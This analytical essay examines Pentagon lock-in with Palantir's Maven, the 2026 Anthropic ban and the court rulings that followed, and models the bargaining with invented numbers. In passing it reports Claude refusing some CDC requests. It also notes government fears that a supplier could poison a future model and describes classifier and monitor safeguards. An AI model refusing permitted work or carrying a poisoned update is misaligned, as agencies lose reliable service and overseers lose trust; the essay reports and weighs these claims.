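By the spring of 2023 the development contract had run out, and the military had to buy licences for the system it had funded. The first batch covered five months and cost $13 million, according to *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023). Contracting officials wrote that they had been studying the market for about two years and that developing a replacement would mean "several years of delays". Officials who want to skip competition must show that only one supplier can meet the need, so they had a reason to make the alternatives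 look poor. Still, Poulson noted reports that a competitor, Rebellion Defense, had failed in its work on Maven.

### How the cost of leaving grows

Lock-in often begins with an easy first purchase. The $1 offer for Claude and discounts from its competitors let federal agencies start using AI at almost no cost. The low price did not tie agencies to one supplier, because three companies made such offers and an agency could have tried them all and kept the best. Leaving becomes harder later, as people arrange their work around the product they picked.

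Much of that cost comes from connecting the product to data. The Army's contracting officials rejected Maven's competitors partly because those products would have needed "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations", or links to the systems that hold military information. By 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The government owns that data, so Palantir cannot keep it, but a competitor would have to rebuild the links, often to old systems with their own formats.

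A new product also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that getting from a call for proposals to permission to operate "could be 18 months" (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). A company that already has approval therefore has a head start unrelated to the quality of its product. Bright, Emeny and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (2026) that secrecy also makes it harder for officials to evaluate alternatives or learn from other programmes.

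Then staff get used to the product. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, though this extrapolates from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought access for every Marine, according to its *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. If the military has shut those down, it cannot easily go back to them. Bright and colleagues add that people who use one AI model for long enough learn its quirks and how far to trust it, and that this knowledge does not transfer well to another model.

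Finally, the buyer loses the skill to do the work itself. Army officials wrote in 2023 that only Palantir's staff knew enough to support its software in the field. Stanley has described paying for licences as an advantage, because "you don't have to worry about development". He is probably right that this is faster, and the Pentagon still intends to build some tools itself. But a department that stops developing software will have fewer people who could replace Maven or tell whether Palantir was charging too much for it.

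The contracts grew along with the use of Maven. When the Pentagon signed Palantir's Maven contract in May 2024, its ceiling was $480 million. The ceiling is now $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme by the end of September and to move all its contracts into the Army's existing agreement with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in its fiscal year 2027 budget.

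The U.S. Army says its agreement with Palantir offers volume discounts, and other parts of the Pentagon can use it too, so officials have a reason to buy more from the company. The Army announced the agreement four months after abruptly cancelling plans for a separate $10 billion software purchase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy*.

Growth on this scale does not by itself prove lock-in. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing "because people like it". But even if soldiers adopted Maven because it was better than what they had, the Pentagon may now be unable to switch if something better appears.

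### Models hidden inside other products

Maven also contains large language models, which Palantir does not make. They answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Palantir connects them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform software. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but users on the classified networks had far fewer options because Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models there. Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude supplied all of Maven's language-model functions.

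Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven used many prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Although Palantir says its software works with any model, one source said the company would have to rebuild parts of it to change models.

A buyer may not know that it relies on a particular model. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, observe that Claude ran beneath Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Amazon's Bedrock service, all of which federal agencies use widely. An agency with contracts for all three might think it had three independent suppliers, but if Anthropic withdrew or changed Claude, all three products could suffer at once. The extent of the disruption would depend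 on how quickly each vendor could substitute another model, and Bedrock already offers several.

Goodwin and Salem treat software written with Claude Code as a further layer of the same problem, since nobody can reliably identify such code afterwards or check every component it relies on. This matters if the government wants to remove every trace of a supplier or fears that the supplier has planted something harmful. It matters much less for dependence, because a program that Claude wrote last year can run today without Claude, and another programmer or model can maintain it. The more serious hidden dependence is in products that call the model each time somebody uses them. The Pentagon seems not to have known the full extent of either kind of reliance, since after the break with Anthropic it had to order its contractors to assess and report their reliance on the company's products.

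### When a buyer stays

The effect of lock-in on bargaining can be put as a simple condition. A buyer stays with a supplier as long as

total cost of the supplier's demands < cost of switching.

The left side covers everything the buyer gives up by staying instead of using the best alternative, such as a higher price, worse service or restrictions on use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army pays $100 million a year for a targeting platform and that a rival offers an equally good one for $80 million. Switching would cost $150 million once: $70 million to reconnect the data, $30 million for security approval, $20 million for retraining and $30 million in lost work. Over five years the current supplier costs the army

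5 × $20 million = $100 million

more than the rival would. That is less than $150 million, so the army stays. The supplier could even raise its price to almost $110 million before the army had a financial reason to leave.

Suppose the supplier also forbids a use that the army values at $15 million a year. The total cost of its demands rises to 5 × $35 million = $175 million, so the army should switch. In this example, the supplier can impose a high price or a restriction, but not both.

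Short planning horizons strengthen lock-in, because an official who counts only the next two years sees a cost of $70 million and stays with the current supplier. An army that already had the rival's product connected and approved might need only $40 million to switch, so its supplier could charge at most $8 million a year above the rival's price. Keeping a second supplier ready also costs money, but better terms from the first may cover that cost.

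Government buyers take the cost of switching suppliers into account. The US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft's office software than Google's would have cost, because it expected switching to cost more than that, according to a 2021 government audit cited by Bright and colleagues.

The condition assumes that a buyer cares only about the deal in front of it. A buyer with many suppliers may accept a loss on one of them to warn the others. In February 2026, as the Pentagon prepared to break with Anthropic, a senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026) that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic was punished for it. On this evidence, officials knew that switching would be difficult and chose to do it anyway.

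### Removing Claude

At the end of that month, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order took effect immediately for most agencies, but it gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already had Claude built into them, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The lawsuits that followed are not over. In mid-November Anthropic was still asking a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the supply-chain-risk designation, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

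Few people involved expected a quick replacement. One official had conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. In March, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. Some delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude, and developers did not want to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Users went back to doing some tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence software contractor RunSafe Security, said approving a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

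The Pentagon kept relying on Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Goodwin and Salem point out that it was odd for a government that considered a product dangerous to give itself six months to stop using it. They take the long phase-out as a sign that the Pentagon was motivated more by a wish to pressure Anthropic than by fear of Claude. The phase-out is also good evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude at the time.

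That dependence ended sooner than Saunders's estimate suggested. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Michael said they liked "a lot better than Anthropic", and xAI's Grok, which they found faster. After the appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, a spokesperson said the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

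Michael had reason to present the change as a success, and there is less evidence from users. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed this on the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Those limits would slow any model. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was far from clear whether the military had stopped depending on Anthropic's technology. But the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, before most of the work had moved.

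Officials' statements also differ slightly. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities" and not for the uses Anthropic refused, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the spokesperson's statement and does not rule out other uses.

By May there was at least one reported exception. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill in finding software vulnerabilities. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Lock-in does not explain this case well, because the model was new and the agency had had little time to build anything around it. The agency seems to have wanted Mythos because no other model was as good. An AI company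 may therefore get more bargaining power from a lead in a dangerous skill than from months of integration, though only until its competitors catch up.

The Pentagon depended on Claude in February, but not deeply. Replacing it took seven or eight months, slightly longer than the order allowed but well short of the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had feared new approvals would take. The Pentagon decides what may run on its networks, so its leaders could speed up approvals once they cared enough. The amounts of money spent and work lost in the change are not public.

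### Competing models on classified networks

The Pentagon could move quickly partly because other suppliers were willing. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. The companies were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. Michael said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies had not yet settled contract details, and the announcement gave no prices or availability dates for the models.

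Not all eight companies with Pentagon agreements offer a substitute for Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) develop frontier models. Reflection works on open-weight models, Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle chiefly supply computing. The three frontier developers may still be enough to replace Claude. All three had agreed by February to lift their ordinary guardrails for Pentagon work, so the Pentagon could switch to one of them without facing Anthropic's restrictions again.

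Roslyn Layton, a technology policy researcher, argues in a commentary for Federal News Network that the new approach gives the Pentagon negotiating power it has lacked for decades. She describes the Pentagon getting connectivity from SpaceX, models from OpenAI and Google, chips from Nvidia, and cloud services from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Having several suppliers helps when they offer the same thing, as OpenAI and Google do, but the Pentagon may depend on all of them if each supplies a different part.

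The Pentagon also has a general rule meant partly to prevent lock-in. In November 2025 Hegseth said that contractors must keep "at least two qualified sources for critical program content". The May 2026 agreements moved language models closer to that standard. But Feinberg's order on Maven, issued within days of Anthropic's formal designation, put more of the military's work on a single company's platform.

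Cheaper models should weaken the developers' position further. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that language models are becoming commodities. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train a model whose reasoning matched or exceeded that of OpenAI's o1, and the cost of running models has fallen steeply. Grogan also argues that open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw, now match the leading commercial ones on most tasks.

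The best open-weight models still trail the leading closed models by some months, and most come from Chinese developers, which makes them awkward for the Pentagon to adopt. A military may not accept that gap for cyber operations that need the strongest available model, but it probably can for summarising reports. Open weights also do not remove other kinds of lock-in. Bright and colleagues cite a 2022 Pentagon memo warning that a buyer can become tied to a supplier of open-source software through specialised expertise.

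### Where lock-in is strongest

The language model is probably the easiest part to replace. The Pentagon replaced it during a war, in a system that Palantir had partly built around Claude, and according to Michael the users were content. The next replacement should be easier because several models are now approved for the same networks.

The government kept ownership of the data it put into Maven, so the data itself creates less lock-in than it might. Switching supplier is difficult because the links that bring the data together and the workflows that use it belong mostly to the platform. Bright and colleagues cite a series of Pentagon experiments, in which officials used a data layer that worked with every vendor's operational systems, as proof that independence is practical. The experiments show that the engineering is possible, but building such a layer for experiments is easier than moving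 80,000 users off a system in daily use.

Cloud suppliers may be harder to leave, but the public evidence is thin. Toh and Mullins mention in a single sentence that parts of the military rely so heavily on one vendor that they have little freedom to switch. Their example is the Navy, which could not move a custom-built cloud off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. The Pentagon has four competing cloud suppliers, but that does not help an office whose software runs on only one of them.

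The platform appears to create the most lock-in. Maven combines the data links, the users' habits, the security approvals and the targeting process, and Palantir owns the software that holds them together. When Maven was much smaller than it is now, the Army estimated that replacing it would take years. The judgement about the platform is less certain than the one about models, because nobody has tried to remove Palantir. Nobody had tried to remove Claude either when people predicted how hard that would be, and an order from the top might again achieve more than contractors expect. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with models that competitors had already built, and in 2023 the Army could find no finished alternative to Maven.

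Competition between model developers may even strengthen Palantir. If the Pentagon can exchange one model for another inside Maven, each developer becomes less important, but all of them still need Palantir to reach the user. Yet Palantir relies on government sales, which limits how hard it could bargain. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could replace it. The large cloud companies may be in a stronger position than Palantir or Anthropic, because they have civilian customers and also run systems that the military cannot easily move.

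## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon responded by trying to exclude the company from military work and from defence contractors' other business. The dispute is the best available test of the argument's third step, that a supplier gains bargaining power when the state relies on it. At the time, Claude supplied all of Maven's language-model functions and officials expected replacing it to be painful, so if the third step is right, Anthropic should have had some power over the terms.

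### From a strategy memo to an ultimatum

Most of the public evidence about the talks comes from the lawsuits that followed. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for about a year. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a human decision. Officials praised Claude, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

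In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers, telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. This language would let the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. He also told officials to choose models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this instruction as covering the safeguards inside a model as well as the terms of a contract.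 Hegseth put speed first, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of spying on Americans that existing law was not written to address. Any manufacturer might argue that its product is not reliable enough for a particular use, and it may well know more about that than the buyer. The surveillance argument is mainly a view of what the law ought to be, on which Anthropic has no special authority.

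Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. They stayed polite, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides were less restrained in public. Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" in a January essay, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

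At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

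These threats contradict each other as statements about national security, because one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. They make more sense as bargaining, since either would leave Anthropic worse off for refusing. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

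### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

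That last sentence went much further than a designation. Taken literally, it would have stopped Amazon and Google, which provide cloud services to the Pentagon, from selling Anthropic the computing power it runs on.

Agencies that had no part in the dispute obeyed at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

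Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, using two laws with similar wording. According to Lawfare, the only publicly reported use of either law before 2026 was in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
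| Warning to the supplier | no ordinary notice, but the Pentagon must explain itself to Congress | notice and a chance to reply, which urgent security needs can delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | a federal district court | only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Under both laws the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

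The talks had not quite ended. On 2 March Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. It called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, after reviewing the company's latest draft with Pentagon lawyers, he emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. It sued in California and in Washington on 9 March.

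### The California rulings

On 26 March, Lin blocked the ban and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures seemed designed to punish the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to change supplier.

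The judge gave final judgment on 27 August, mostly for Anthropic. She held that § 3252 applies to covert acts such as hacking and sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary of the United States by openly refusing a contract term.

The government had also abandoned its most alarming claim, which Michael had made to the court in March, that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Claude Gov was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what users typed. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the maker of any opaque model could do that. Anthropic differed only in that officials said they no longer trusted it.

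Lin's findings also mean that Anthropic had less control than either side publicly implied. Its usage policy for military customers was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no way to monitor compliance and no technical means of enforcing it.

Lin then found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public criticism. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government replied that it would hardly have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin thought the continued talks suggested instead that officials were content to make a quiet deal with Anthropic once they had made a public example of it.

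She also found that the government had denied the company due process by banning it without warning or a chance to respond. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government's files contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

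Lin ruled against Anthropic on some of its claims. She rejected its argument that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

### The decision in Washington

The appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At the May hearing, one of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within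 bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

The D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must mean something hostile because it appears in a list beginning with sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas gave it its ordinary meaning of arranging or controlling. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, and that the company's reasons are irrelevant. He accepted that it acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

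Two incidents persuaded the majority that the risk was real. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was probably the episode behind the report that an update had crippled the agency's AI. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

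Lin had examined the same incidents and found them much less significant. The health agency was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. It is unclear whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. The incidents give a cautious commander a fair reason to prefer another supplier, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would disrupt a military system.

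On the other points the majority mostly deferred to Hegseth. It held that he could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to The National Law Review. It also held that he could exclude the company first and hear its objections later, because the need was urgent. The majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's public views for years and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term.

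Henderson, appointed by the first President Bush, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed beside it, and warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor in a dispute over terms could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Lawyers who advise contractors have quickly found examples. The National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk, because it too could deny the government access. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same would apply to a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

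The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since the statutes are worded differently. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. But the refusal does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those wider measures, and retaliation seems the better explanation for them.

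On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They called the Pentagon's process a "sham" that would let future administrations punish any company that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court, Foretek reported. Such requests usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote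 on 20 November.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with contractors on their non-Pentagon work.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman later said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published some of the terms but not the full text or the type of contract.

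The published terms allow any lawful use. They address surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which OpenAI says apply "as they exist today". On 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter from employees of OpenAI and Google, Altman posted amendments. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

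These limits look much like the ones Anthropic wanted, but in Tillipman's analysis they differ in who interprets them. Anthropic reportedly sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. Under OpenAI's terms, the government decides what the law allows when a question comes up, and the company can dispute that decision only afterwards, perhaps months or years later. The word "intentionally" also gives officials room to argue that information about Americans was a by-product of some other task.

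OpenAI places more weight on its technical safeguards, which it calls a safety stack. It says its models run only in the cloud, where it controls access to them and can run and update classifiers. These are programs that screen what users ask and what the model produces. Staff with security clearances are also involved. If this works as described, OpenAI could block a forbidden use while it was happening, which a contract cannot do. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

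The Pentagon rejected a supplier that could not interfere with a model in use and accepted one that said it could. OpenAI's classifiers would seem to be as much of a supply-chain risk as Claude's training under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate". The Pentagon's choice is easier to understand if it cared mainly about who had the final say. Altman accepted that the Pentagon did when he told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

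Nobody outside the agreement knows what would happen if the safety stack blocked something lawful. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo indicates how the Pentagon would respond, since it treats suppliers' safeguards as obstacles. Altman seemed to think the government would put up with the safeguards as long as OpenAI's models were the best. He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

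### A simple model of the bargaining

The competitors' willingness helps to explain why Anthropic could not get its terms. In a negotiation, each side compares the deal on offer with its *fallback*, which is what it gets if there is no deal. It accepts only if

value of the deal > value of the fallback.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon with Anthropic's two limits and 110 without them. For Anthropic, the contract is worth 20 with the limits and −10 without them, because it would lose more in staff, reputation and principle by dropping the limits than it would gain from the contract. If the talks fail and nobody punishes anyone, Anthropic gets 0.

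| Situation | Pentagon's fallback | Anthropic's fallback | Deal both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor is ready | 60 | 0 | Claude with the limits |
| Competitors are ready | 105 | 0 | none |
| Competitors are ready and Anthropic expects exclusion to hurt | 105 | −25 | Claude without the limits |

The top row resembles 2025, when the Pentagon accepted the limits. Once competitors offer nearly the same thing without limits, the Pentagon prefers them to a restricted Claude. Anthropic still gains nothing by giving in, so the two sides stop working together. But exclusion makes refusing worse for Anthropic than conceding.

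Competitors also make the Pentagon's threat to exclude Anthropic believable. With a fallback worth 60, the Pentagon would lose 40 by excluding Anthropic rather than accepting the limits, so Anthropic might reasonably call its bluff. With a fallback worth 105, the Pentagon loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

Anthropic's choice also depends on whether it expects the courts to strike down the exclusion. Suppose its payoff is −50 if the exclusion lasts and −10 if it concedes. If the company thinks the exclusion has an even chance of lasting, the expected payoff from refusing is 0.5 × −50 = −25, so it should concede. If it thinks judges will probably strike the exclusion down and puts the chance of it lasting at one in ten, the expected payoff from refusing is −5, so it should refuse.

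Anthropic did refuse, perhaps because it counted on the courts or valued its limits more than these numbers reflect. It told Lin's court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Michael's "very close" email suggests that some wording might have satisfied both sides, as OpenAI's did. The model has only two options, so it leaves out the possibility of a vaguely worded contract.

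Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that its Pentagon agreement could bring in each year. Anthropic had a reason to make its losses look large, since it was asking a court for help, but some of the damage was visible. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

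The D.C. Circuit judges doubted the harm to Anthropic's reputation, because investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion after the exclusion. Lin gave such figures little weight, since they came after her injunction had blocked the widest measures. She is probably right, because the company's growth shows that it could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, which was never much in doubt, but not that it could have survived Hegseth's original order. If Amazon and Google had obeyed that order literally, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing power as well as some customers.

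The Defense Production Act would have worked differently, by preventing Anthropic from walking away. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the act, so no court decided whether it reaches that far. But according to Tillipman, the Washington Post also reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. This is a weakness in the third step of the argument, because the more a government needs a domestic supplier, the more reason it has to compel that supplier as well as to give way.

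### A private veto or a public punishment

People who side with the Pentagon think Anthropic asked for a power that no company should have, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit before the September ruling.

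The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander who has to call a supplier during an attack is not fully in command. The refusal over surveillance raises a similar difficulty. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it, but Anthropic would in effect have changed it by contract for one customer.

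Still, a company that declines to sell something has a veto only if the buyer cannot get it elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. Hegseth's complaint about a veto was therefore valid mainly for the months it would take to replace Claude. It would be much more serious against a supplier the Pentagon could not replace.

Anthropic's defenders see the government as the greater threat to freedom, and the scope of the ban supports their view. If officials feared an unreliable model, they could have removed it from military systems. Instead, they targeted the company's other customers, in posts that attacked its politics. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Other contractors could see that the same might happen to them. Several technology trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared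 similar treatment without any findings or process. The former officials warned in their brief that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation.

A reader can accept much of both accounts. Anthropic may have wanted more say over military decisions than a supplier should have, and the government may have responded with measures it had no right to take. But the harm from the government's measures is better established. They took effect within hours, and a court found that they violated the Constitution, while the danger from Anthropic's limits was mostly a prediction about future operations.

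### Whether the state is the stronger side

Anthropic lost its place as a supplier when it refused the Pentagon's terms, which should not have happened if AI companies had the power that Chen and colleagues fear. The Pentagon found a replacement willing to accept its terms the same day and moved nearly all its classified work to other models within months. Anthropic sued under two laws and won under one, but the government needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out. The administration has since proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. The draft would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis on the basis of their suppliers' own policies.

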